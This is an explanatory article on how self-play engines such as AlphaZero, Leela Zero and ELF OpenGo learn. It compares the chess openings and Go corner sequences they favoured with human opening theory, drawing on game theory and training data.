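# Self-play game engines and human opening theory: what AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo rediscovered, rejected and missed

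## How self-play engines learn, and what a right answer in a game is

A self-play engine is a program that learns a board game by playing against itself. Its designers give it the rules, which also determine who has won, but no human knowledge of how to play well. In 2017 the London company DeepMind described two such programs, AlphaGo Zero for the game of Go and AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started by playing random moves and became stronger than any human player, AlphaZero within a day.

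The programs also came to open their games in familiar ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve chess openings people play most, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and used them often in training. Two months earlier, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) had reported that five standard corner sequences from professional Go appeared during AlphaGo Zero's training. People took centuries to settle on moves like these, while the programs found them within hours or days without seeing a human game.

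One explanation is that these openings are correct, so anyone who keeps correcting mistakes will eventually find them. Another is that many openings are equally good and the overlap has some other cause, perhaps a weakness that programs and people share. To decide between the two, we need to know what a correct move is and exactly what the training corrects.

In chess, opening theory is what people have collectively judged to be good first moves and replies. White has twenty legal first moves, and serious games usually follow lines that others have already played, published and debated. The Ruy Lopez, for instance, begins with both sides advancing the king's pawn two squares and bringing out a knight, after which White's bishop attacks Black's knight (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). A line is considered good, though not proven so, because strong players keep scoring well with it and nobody has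 found a move that refutes it.

Go has its own opening theory. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Corners take the fewest stones to surround, because the edges of the board already close off two sides, so most games start there. Players memorise joseki, standard corner sequences that they consider fair to both sides. Typically one player gets the corner and the other gets a wall of stones facing the centre, which is useful later. A joseki fills only one corner, so whether it is fair depends on the stones elsewhere on the board. That makes a joseki harder to judge as right or wrong than a whole game.

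### One value, possibly many sound moves

In both chess and Go, two players with opposed interests take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, and the game has to end. (Chess ends because of its drawing rules. For AlphaZero, a third repetition or fifty moves without progress made an automatic draw. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after at most 722 moves.) In any game with these features, every position has a definite result under perfect play by both sides, called its game-theoretic value.

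The definition works backwards from the end. Write $v^*(s)$ for the value of position $s$ to the player about to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules supply $v^*(s)$. If not, then

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. Finished positions get their values from the rules, positions one move from the end get theirs from the finished ones, and so on back to the empty board or the starting array. The largest number in a finite list is a single number, so each position has exactly one value. Several moves can tie for that largest number, though. A move is sound if it keeps the value, that is, if $-v^*(s_a) = v^*(s)$, and a position may have one sound move or dozens.

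In chess, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Game theorists call this result Zermelo's theorem, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extended it to every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. Schwalbe and Walker, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and showed that most modern statements of the theorem are only partly related to what he did.

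The theorem guarantees that an answer exists but gives no practical way to find it. People have found the exact answer for some smaller games, including Connect Four. For chess, Silver and colleagues note the common belief that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it.

### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to illustrate this. With perfect play the game is a draw, whichever of the nine squares the first player takes. Two perfect players can therefore prefer different openings without either making a mistake.

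Now suppose X opens in the corner, on square 1. O has eight possible replies, and seven of them lose. If O takes the opposite corner, 9, X takes 3 and threatens to complete the top row, so O has to block on 2. X then takes 7 and threatens both 4 and 5, and O can stop only one of them. If O replies on 2, X takes the centre, O has to block on 9, and X takes 7, threatening 3 and 4. If O replies on 3, X takes 7, O has to block on 4, and X takes 9, threatening 5 and 8. If O replies on 6, X takes the centre, O has to block on 9, and X takes 3, threatening 2 and 7. Replies on 4, 7 and 8 are mirror images of these cases. Only the centre draws, so any two perfect players must both reply there, however they learned the game.

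| X opens on | Number of such squares | Replies that hold the draw |
|---|---|---|
| a corner | 4 | 1 of 8: the centre |
| the middle of an edge | 4 | 4 of 8: the centre, the two adjoining corners, the opposite edge |
| the centre | 1 | 4 of 8: any corner |

Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* nevertheless ranks the corner as the strongest opening, because only one of O's eight possible replies avoids a loss. All nine openings have the same game-theoretic value, since each leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but the corner gives X better odds against an opponent who errs. If O picks the first reply at random and both sides then play perfectly, X wins 7/8 of the time from a corner and 1/2 of the time from the centre or an edge.

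Human opening theory mixes these two standards. A chess player who recommends an opening may mean that it keeps the game balanced, that opponents tend to make mistakes against it, or a bit of both. The training method described below has the same ambiguity.

### Agreeing on values, on moves and on concepts

When two players, or a player and a program, turn out to "agree" about a game, the word can cover quite different findings.

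Two players may agree on a position's value, meaning that both expect the same result from it. A position has only one true value, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share an error.

Whether perfect players must choose the same move depends on the position. After a corner opening in tic-tac-toe they have only one correct reply, but on the empty board they can choose any of the nine squares. If two separately trained programs both kept opening in the corner, the game-theoretic value could not explain their agreement, though something else might, such as the 7/8 above. If one program opened in the corner and the other in the centre, that would not be evidence that either had made a mistake.

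Agreement on concepts concerns how a player reaches its judgements. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Its simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one scores how freely each side's pieces can move. Perfect play does not require any particular concept. Tic-tac-toe has 765 essentially different positions, and a table with the right move for each would never lose. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 tic-tac-toe program never loses either, but it follows a short list of rules: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise make a fork (two threats at once), and so on. The table and the program agree on the value of every position, but only the program has anything that corresponds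 to a fork.

In one number game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. When the numbers are arranged in a 3 × 3 magic square, the game is identical to tic-tac-toe. Someone who had only played the number version could play both perfectly by thinking about sums, while everyone else thinks about lines. So the claim that people and a program share a concept needs evidence beyond the fact that both play well.

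### The engines

Most of the evidence about self-play and human theory comes from a handful of programs.

- AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, October 2017) plays Go. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had trained on human games first.
- AlphaZero (DeepMind, December 2017) is a more general form of the same method, with a separately trained copy for each of chess, shogi and Go.
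- Leela Zero (October 2017) is an open-source Go program that the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto based on DeepMind's account of AlphaGo Zero.
- Leela Chess Zero (January 2018) is its chess counterpart, which Gary Linscott and others adapted from Leela Zero and which runs on volunteers' computers.
- KataGo (February 2019) is David Wu's open-source Go program. Volunteers now generate its training games, and a new release came out as recently as August 2026.
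- Stockfish is an open-source chess engine of the older kind, and the reigning computer champion of 2016 when DeepMind chose it as AlphaZero's opponent. In that version, Stockfish 8, programmers had written the rules for judging a position by hand.

AlphaZero started with much less built-in chess knowledge than Stockfish 8, which had scores for king safety, pawn structure, trapped pieces and many other features, along with a book of opening moves and tables of exact endgame results. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, a network shaped to fit the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a cap on the length of a game.

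### The training loop

At the centre of AlphaZero is a neural network, a large adjustable function with parameters $\theta$. It takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one per move, and $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. People call the part that produces $\mathbf{p}$ the policy network and the part that produces $v$ the value network, although in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero they share almost all of their structure. The probabilities in $\mathbf{p}$ are the prior, the weight each move has before any look-ahead. At the start of training $\theta$ is random, so $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are arbitrary.

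The program does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that builds up a tree of possible continuations one path at a time. For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree it records the prior $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average $Q(s,a)$ of all the evaluations reached through that move. A single pass, which DeepMind calls a simulation, starts at the current position and goes down the tree, choosing at each step the move with the largest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. In the AlphaGo Zero paper Silver and colleagues give the second term as

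$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

with $c$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. $U$ is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits pile up. When the pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and every average along the path takes in the new number. If the game is over at that point, the score comes from the rules and the network has no say. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each training move, AlphaZero 800.

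In a made-up example with $c = 1$, a position has two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Positions after A keep evaluating to −0.4 and positions after B to +0.2. The search favours A at first, then shifts to B because A's average value is lower. After 800 simulations, A has had about 36 visits and B about 764. Dividing these counts by their total gives the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, roughly 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, which reverse the prior's preference for A.

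The program then picks a move at random in proportion to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays it, and searches again for the other side. To keep the games varied, the designers add random noise to the priors at the root of each search, scaled to the typical number of legal moves in that game. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. As a shortcut, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its search evaluated as clearly lost, so the result of those games came from the program's own evaluation instead of the rules. DeepMind set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won, and checked this by having it play one game in ten to the end without resigning.

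Each position in a finished game now comes with two targets, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $c'$ is another constant, unrelated to the one in the search. The first term compares the predicted result with the real one: a prediction of +0.6 costs 0.16 if the player wins and 2.56 if the player loses. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the prior equals the search probabilities. In the example above it is about 1.54 before training, and it would drop to about 0.20 if $\mathbf{p}$ came to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

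The adjusted network then plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters. In chess, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

### Why the targets are better than the network's own guesses

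Search pushes the network towards better play, which training on its own raw output would not do. The prior comes from a single look at the position, while $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions, some of them close enough to the end of the game that the rules decide the result. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes in one way of choosing moves and usually returns a much stronger one. Training copies the improvement into the network, and the next search starts from the improved network. According to McGrath and colleagues, each new batch of self-play games only has to be slightly better than the games already in the training store.

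In tic-tac-toe, for example, this would correct O's mistake of answering a corner opening on the adjacent edge square. An untrained network can't usefully evaluate the resulting position, but X can force a win in only five more moves, so a few hundred simulations will reach finished games and most of the visits will shift to the winning line. X starts winning from there, and $v$ for that position goes up. Searches that begin one move earlier, with O still to reply, then evaluate the edge move as bad for O and favor other replies. Corrections therefore spread backwards from the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. The same happens in chess, but the games are much longer and the corrections reach the opening last.

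Averaging may also help. Stockfish 8 and similar engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes a single evaluation from deep in the tree to the top, including any large error in it. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages over many positions. The argument is plausible, but they ran no experiment that isolates the effect.

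### Why nothing guarantees perfect play

The loop is a version of policy iteration, a classic procedure that alternates between evaluating the current way of playing and improving it. In a game small enough to store every position in a table, the procedure ends in perfect play if both steps are exact. Chess and Go are much too large for that, so Silver and colleagues use a scheme they call approximate policy iteration, and each approximation can let errors persist.

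The search can overlook a good move. With $c$ at 1, a move that has a prior of 0.001 and no visits yet gets a bonus of only 0.028 after 800 simulations. If the favourite is averaging +0.1, the search never tries the neglected move, however good it is. The added noise is meant to prevent this, but it applies only at the root, so a refutation three moves further down can still be missed. The formula would eventually try every move if simulations were unlimited, but 800 can be too few.

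The network trains on its own games, so it gets no corrections for types of position that it never plays into. The same network also plays both sides. If it misjudges a structure, the player who could exploit the mistake misjudges it too, and the game results may never expose the error.

Finally, $v$ approaches the average result of a position between players as good as the program currently is, rather than the game-theoretic value, because the number that minimises squared error is an average. If positions that look alike to the network win three times in four and lose once, the best prediction is +0.5, which is not the true value of any position. A theoretical draw that is hard to defend will look like an advantage for the attacker, as the corner opening does in tic-tac-toe while O still makes mistakes. The gap between $v$ and the true value closes only as play in those positions improves.

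DeepMind's match results show that AlphaZero did not learn to play Go or shogi perfectly. A perfect player can lose as one colour, if the starting position is a forced win for the other, but never as both. In a hundred games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training, AlphaZero won 60 and lost 19 as White and 21 as Black. At least 19 of those losses were therefore avoidable, whichever colour wins with perfect play. In shogi, it lost five games as White and three as Black against the champion program Elmo. The chess match doesn't settle the question, because AlphaZero lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish 8, and an imperfect player can also go unbeaten against a weaker opponent.

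## Go corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero

Corners are a convenient place to compare self-play with human theory in Go. A game has four of them and the same small shapes keep coming up, so anyone with the game records can count them. AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The five professional joseki that Silver and colleagues found in those games were the small avalanche, attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press, the knight's move pincer, and a pincer with a move on the 3-3 point. (A pincer hems in an opponent's stone from the far side. Players name points by their distance from the two nearest edges, so the 3-3 point is on the third line from both.)

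All five appeared within the three days, but the paper dates each joseki by the first game that contained it. In training the program chose its first 30 moves partly at random and played 25,000 games per iteration, so a sequence could appear once by accident. The frequencies are more informative, and they show that these five joseki were never a large part of AlphaGo Zero's play. In the paper's plots, none rises above 0.004 and one stays below 0.000025, while the scale for one of the sequences the program favoured goes up to 0.035. The paper gives no count of common joseki that never appeared.

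The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played most changed during training. After 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. The plots of its most common sequences include one for the 1-1 point, the very corner of the board, where a stone surrounds almost nothing. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, and it later switched to a new variation. The rest of its play improved over the same period. At 3 hours it focused on capturing stones, as a beginner does, and at 19 hours it had the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. A game from hour 70 has several battles running at once and ends in a half-point win for White.

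Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested whether a program learns the opening last, as one would expect because corrections spread backwards from the end of the game. They trained Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, also without human games, and tracked how often the network's moves during training matched those of an earlier strong version and those of professionals. Agreement on moves 1–60 lagged only slightly, and they traced the lag to overfitting early in the run. Agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They suspect that the network quickly learns the easy positions at every stage of the game and then improves on the hard ones.

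### The 3-3 invasion, move by move

The sequence that AlphaGo Zero favoured after 47 hours starts from a Black stone on the 4-4 point. The textbook version goes as follows, where the first number is the distance from the right-hand edge and the second the distance from the top:

1. White plays 3-3, between Black's stone and the corner.
2. Black blocks at 4-3.
3. White extends to 3-4.
4. Black extends to 4-5, staying one line ahead.
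5. White reaches under the block at 4-2.
6. Black stops the advance at 5-2.
7. White connects back at 3-2.
8. Black fills the weak point at 5-3.

White usually adds a ninth move down the right-hand side so that Black can't kill the group. White now has a small, safe territory in the corner. Black has a solid wall facing the rest of the board and plays next.

Professionals knew this sequence well but objected to playing it early. A wall is most useful on a nearly empty board, so teachers told students not to invade the corner until other stones nearby had reduced the wall's value. Engines invade much sooner, often when the 4-4 stone has no support. They also tend to skip moves 5 to 8. White plays elsewhere after Black's move 4, which leaves gaps in Black's wall and saves White a turn.

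If players assumed that White would complete the textbook joseki when they judged the invasion, they may have assessed that sequence correctly but still misjudged the invasion. A different continuation can change the value of the first move.

### Variations that professionals had not played

The published games of the final AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days in a second run, contain other novelties. In the forum thread *AlphaGo Zero*, from the week the paper came out, Uberdude described one that occurs in 8 of 20 games against AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program. One player has a 4-4 stone, the other approaches it from both sides, and a fourteen-move exchange ends with the owner of the 4-4 stone capturing the stones inside. Uberdude found no example in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero always took the capturing side. Both programs kept entering the sequence, so each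 apparently evaluated it as at least even for its own side.

Uberdude thought AlphaGo Zero was probably closer to correct, partly because it won 7 of those 8 games. But AlphaGo Zero won 89 of the 100 games in its match against Master, so 7 of 8 is about the result to expect if the sequence made no difference.

Evidence that the program rejected a human joseki can be just as weak. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, an article on the Go website 361points, discusses a wedging move that players use when an opponent has approached their 4-4 stone from both sides. The article's oldest example is from 1881, and professionals were still playing the move in 2017. It appears in none of AlphaGo Zero's published games, where the program tends to attach a stone to one of the approaching stones. AlphaGo Master usually makes a solid connection instead. The article leaves open whether the human move is bad or only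 slightly inferior. A few dozen games are too few to settle that, and all three moves could be sound.

### Why ladders came late

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, one of the first things people learn about Go. A player captures a stone, or a connected group, by filling the last empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with only one empty point next to it. The defender extends to that point, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. The defender extends again at a right angle, the attacker answers the same way, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole group. If one of the defender's stones lies in the path, the group connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker's stones scattered and weak.

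Every step of a ladder is the same, so a beginner can follow the diagonal by eye and check what is at the end. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic tactics.

Part of the explanation is the length of a ladder. A chase from one corner to the opposite one takes about fifty moves, and each simulation adds only one position to the search tree. Reading the ladder to its end therefore takes about fifty simulations down a single line, and the search will follow that line so far only if the prior already favours continuing at every step. Training examples may also be scarce, because once a program learns that running from a ladder usually loses, it stops running, and later self-play games contain few complete ladders.

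Tian and colleagues suspect that ladders are difficult because AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo both use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a point with its immediate neighbours. Such networks are good at recognising local shapes, but a ladder can depend on a stone fifteen lines away, and the researchers think the networks resort to memorising particular situations. Distance can't be the whole problem, because AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 of these layers, enough for information to cross a 19-line board twice. More likely, the networks have trouble learning to repeat the same step many times, though the researchers did not test this by trying another kind of network.

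"ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" measured how well the program handled 100 ladder positions over the course of its training. Its mistake rate fluctuated, rising when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, was reduced, and then falling again. Searching with 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them, and the paper concludes that the program never fully mastered ladders.

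An early version of ELF OpenGo nevertheless won all twenty of its games against four of the world's top thirty professionals. Its predicted chance of winning dropped suddenly in some of them, and the paper names ladders among the weaknesses behind these drops, but the professionals couldn't hold on to the advantage. The same version lost 18 of 998 games to Leela Zero, at least one of them because it misread a ladder, according to Uberdude in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. This matters for opening theory because many joseki are playable only if a certain ladder works. An engine that misreads the ladder can also misjudge the joseki, even if it beats players who read the ladder correctly.

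### A network trained on human games

To see what self-play contributes, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same structure as AlphaGo Zero's, on amateur games from the online server KGS. They then tested both networks on a separate set of professional games, measuring how often each network's top-ranked move matched the professional's and how far its predicted result was from the real one. On the scale they used for the second measure, always predicting an even game gives an error of 0.25.

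| Network | Matches the professional's move | Error in predicting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

(Blocks are groups of layers, so 40 blocks make a deeper network. One sentence in the authors' manuscript says that the human-trained network predicted results better, but the manuscript's own table of errors, used here, shows the reverse.)

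Although the human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, AlphaGo Zero predicted the winner more accurately. It also played better, beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

The comparison of how well the networks predict game results is not quite fair. A fixed collection of human games provides only one result per game, and a network can memorise them. To prevent this, the researchers gave results only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero had a constant supply of new games and trained at full weight. Its lower error may come partly from having more data, not only from the better quality of its games.

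According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network structure as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. The result shows that a program can do without human games, but it doesn't show that starting from them did any harm, because the two programs differed in several ways.

A program that has never seen a human game can match about 50% of human moves partly because many moves in Go are close to forced, such as saving a large group from capture, and any competent player will find them. Opening moves leave more choice. When Tian and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, ELF OpenGo's match rate reached about 46% before a tenth of its training was complete, then stayed there while the program became much stronger. The match rates for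 early, middle and late moves levelled off at different rates, which Tian and colleagues attribute to early moves being more ambiguous.

### Leela Zero's corner patterns

AlphaGo Zero's preferences could have been an accident of one training run, and Leela Zero is the closest thing to a repeat of that run. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes it as one of the most faithful reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers' computers generated its self-play games until training ended in February 2021. All the games were public, so outsiders could follow its openings in more detail than DeepMind's published material allowed for AlphaGo Zero.

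361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* counts corner patterns in up to 1,000 training games from each of about 110 successive versions of the network. It covers every 9 × 9 corner containing between two and twelve stones, as long as no stone outside the pattern touches it. Rotations, reflections and colour swaps count as the same pattern. The data show how the stones were arranged but not the order in which the program played them.

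The simplest 3-3 invasion pattern, a 4-4 stone with an enemy stone at 3-3, was extremely rare in the first third of the versions. It then rose sharply, reaching about 5% of all corner patterns in some versions. It was the most common pattern over the whole period, and the next eleven were related 3-3 shapes. The knight's move approach to a corner stone, which is standard in human play, ranked thirteenth.

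Leela Zero's enclosures, pairs of stones that guard a corner together, also changed across versions. It first adopted the one-space enclosure, which leaves a single empty point between the stones. That enclosure's share jumped to about 2% of patterns in one version, fell, recovered, and then slowly declined. The two-space enclosure became more common as the one-space enclosure declined. The author notes that AlphaGo also tended to play the two-space enclosure.

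Leela Zero also played the 1-1 point, as an invasion under a 4-4 stone. The move still appeared about once in 250,000 patterns in the later versions, probably because the program chose its first 30 training moves partly at random. A few accidental appearances like these make first-occurrence dates hard to interpret.

AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero both played poor corner moves at first, then came to favour the 3-3 invasion without human games to copy it from. But they shared a method, including the network type, the search and the random opening moves, so a bias in that method would affect both.

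### ELF OpenGo games in Leela Zero's training

Leela Zero was independent of other engines for only part of its history. Facebook (2018) released ELF OpenGo and its trained network on 2 May 2018. The company first reported 200 wins in 200 games against Leela Zero, but corrected this to 198 wins and 2 losses after rerunning the games because Leela Zero had had less thinking time than intended. Someone soon converted the network to run in Leela Zero's software. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* reports that the converted network beat Leela Zero's own best network by 402 games to 29.

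ELF OpenGo also supplied training data for Leela Zero. Posts in *Leela Zero progress thread*, a forum discussion from about June 2018, treat the use of its games as common knowledge. According to one post, there were more than 200,000 of these games, and the main developer, Pascutto, would not let them exceed half of the 500,000-game training window. This account is second-hand, and the posts don't give the date of the first ELF game used in training, but ELF OpenGo became public only in May, and by about June the volunteers were discussing how soon its games would reach the limit.

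The pattern count above stops on 24 March 2018, more than five weeks before the release of ELF OpenGo, so the program could not have influenced the surge in 3-3 invasions or the switch of enclosures.

The late May results are harder to interpret. The 3-3 invasion fell to tenth place among corner patterns in the version that took over around 20 May, and to twelfth in the version of 21 May. The most common pattern now came from a knight's move approach to the 4-4 stone, and 361points noted several follow-ups long popular with human players. 361points leaves open whether ELF OpenGo caused the change. Another possible cause, mentioned in the forum posts, is a new setting for how randomly the program chose its training moves, introduced at about the same time. Leela Zero may also have moved on by itself, as AlphaGo Zero did after hour 47.

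A move can become less popular without being refuted. If the invasion and the approach are both sound, a tiny difference in their evaluations is enough to make a program switch from one to the other, and another can make it switch back.

After May 2018, Leela Zero trained partly on ELF OpenGo's games, so a habit that the two engines share from then on could have come from those games and doesn't count as an independent discovery. The games could not have brought human theory into Leela Zero, because ELF OpenGo also trained without human games.

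The mixing did not make the engines agree on everything. In *Learning Elfish*, Uberdude compared their estimates of Black's chance of winning from the empty board, with White receiving 7.5 points of komi for moving second. AlphaGo gave Black 46.7%, Leela Zero's network number 157 gave 46.5%, and the first and second versions of ELF OpenGo gave 49.2% and about 52%. The half point in the komi rules out draws, so one side must win with perfect play. Only the second version of ELF OpenGo favored Black, so the engines can't all have favored the correct side.

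They also differed on the second move. When Black opened on a 4-4 point and White answered on the 3-4 point of an adjacent corner, the newer ELF OpenGo lowered its estimate of White's winning chances by 8 percentage points. People have played the 3-4 point for generations, and two-space enclosures like the ones Leela Zero came to favour typically start from it. ELF OpenGo's estimate alone can't show whether it had found a real fault that the other engines missed or had badly misjudged one of the most ordinary openings in Go.

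### Professionals after AlphaGo

361points calls the early 3-3 invasion of an unsupported 4-4 stone the biggest blind spot in human Go. That is a strong claim, since nobody has proved that the early invasion is sound, let alone better than waiting. But several engines converged on it, including AlphaGo Master, even though its training started from human games. Uberdude noticed that the games AlphaGo Master's line of programs played against itself contain more early 3-3 invasions than Master's online games against people.

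Professionals also adopted the early 3-3 invasion, which is now an ordinary part of their openings. They had started studying engine games almost as soon as there were any. Ke Jie, then the world's best player, lost to AlphaGo 3–0 in May 2017. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that he then studied the program's moves for ideas and won 22 games in a row against human opponents. By February 2019, an official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional Go body, had told Facebook (2019) that almost every competitive professional in Korea analysed games with ELF OpenGo.

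The official was speaking in Facebook's own announcement, and a winning streak by the world's best player could have many causes. Both reports show that professionals used the engines, but not how much their openings changed as a result. Measuring that would require a count of professional corner patterns before and after 2016, like the one 361points made for Leela Zero.

Any comparison between people and engines has to account for when the human games were played. The professional games that Tian and colleagues used end in 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so those players had no superhuman engine to copy. A professional who invaded at 3-3 in 2019 had probably seen an engine do it first, in which case the two did not arrive at the move independently.

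## Chess openings in AlphaZero

Chess openings are a better test of overlap with human theory than Go corner sequences, because they have names and enough recorded games to rank them by popularity. Silver and colleagues could therefore check all twelve of the most popular openings instead of picking examples. They plotted the share of AlphaZero's training games that contained each opening as training progressed, and AlphaZero used all twelve often.

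(In chess notation, a letter names the piece and the rest names the square it goes to: K, Q, R and B stand for king, queen, rook and bishop, N for knight, and a pawn has no letter. An x marks a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black, as in 1...e5. Castling is a single move that takes the king towards the corner and brings a rook out beside it.)

As with the Go joseki, how often a program plays an opening matters more than its first appearance. If both sides chose among their legal moves at random, one game in twenty would start with 1. c4, the English Opening. The Ruy Lopez requires five particular moves in a row, so it would occur about once in nine million games. Random play would therefore produce about five Ruy Lopez games in the 44 million of AlphaZero's training, but it can't explain why a program plays the opening regularly.

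Silver and colleagues looked for humans' favourite openings in AlphaZero's games, so their result leaves out any opening that AlphaZero played often but people did not play.

AlphaZero also played 100 games against Stockfish 8 from each of the twelve openings, and it won all twelve matches convincingly. AlphaZero could evidently handle many kinds of position. The results don't show that the openings are sound, since a much stronger player can win from a slightly bad position.

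DeepMind published ten games from the main match, in which the programs chose their own openings. AlphaZero played White in eight, beginning with 1. d4 in six and 1. Nf3 in two. Three of the eight reached a line of the Queen's Indian Defence in which White gives up a pawn with 7. d5. The Spanish grandmaster Illescas (2018) points out in *The AI of Google Learns Chess and Defeats Stockfish* that human players already knew this sacrifice. He objects that Stockfish had to play without its opening book. In two of the three games, Stockfish replied 11...Bf6, which he calls a serious mistake that any opening book warns against. His objection is a good reason to discount the match score, but AlphaZero had no book either and still found the sacrifice.

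### When the standard openings appeared

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again for a million steps, each an adjustment of the parameters based on 4,096 positions, and saved the network every 1,000 steps. This let them see which moves the prior favoured at each stage of training, before any search.

For the first 25,000 training steps, the prior gave all twenty first moves roughly equal weight. Standard openings became dominant between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The switch to 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Over the same period the network settled on four replies to it: 1...e5, 1...c5 (the Sicilian Defence), 1...e6 (the French) and 1...c6 (the Caro-Kann). Black has twenty legal replies, so these four started with 20% of the weight, and McGrath and colleagues found that their share soon rose to 80%.

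Other moves gained weight and then lost it. After 1. e4 e5, both 2. Nf3 and 2. d4 gained weight quickly, but the network dropped 2. d4 almost as fast. The standard human objection to 2. d4 is that after 2...exd4 3. Qxd4 Nc6, Black has developed a knight and attacked the queen, so White has to spend another move on the queen.

At least one fully trained version of AlphaZero seems to have chosen the French (1...e6) and the Caro-Kann (1...c6) in only a small share of its replies to 1. e4. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) found that their program strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, a branch of the Ruy Lopez, which begins with 1...e5 instead. Leading players use both the French and the Caro-Kann, though, and nobody has shown that either one loses.

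McGrath and colleagues explain the sudden arrival of the openings by what the network had learned just before. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its predictions came to depend on material, meaning the number and value of each side's remaining pieces. A good first move gives the pieces more room, but that only helps a player who can turn the room into captures and the captures into a win. Until the network learns to do this, 1. e4 scores no better than a poor move like 1. f3, so the search doesn't favor it.

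The random games at the start of training do not explain the delay. They supplied a million positions, which lasted fewer than 250 steps at 4,096 positions per step. By step 25,000, the program had also made 25 updates to the network that generated its games. McGrath and colleagues expect the timing to shift if these updates are more or less frequent, so the figure of 25,000 is specific to this training set-up.

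### Counting first moves

McGrath and colleagues compared this history with human games from ChessBase, a commercial database whose oldest game dates from 1475. They measured how widely each side spread its first moves using entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of move $i$. If all twenty moves are equally likely, each has a share of 1/20 and $H = \log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. If one move has the whole share, $H$ is 0. The number $2^H$ is easier to interpret. It gives the effective number of moves, that is, how many equally likely moves would have the same entropy.

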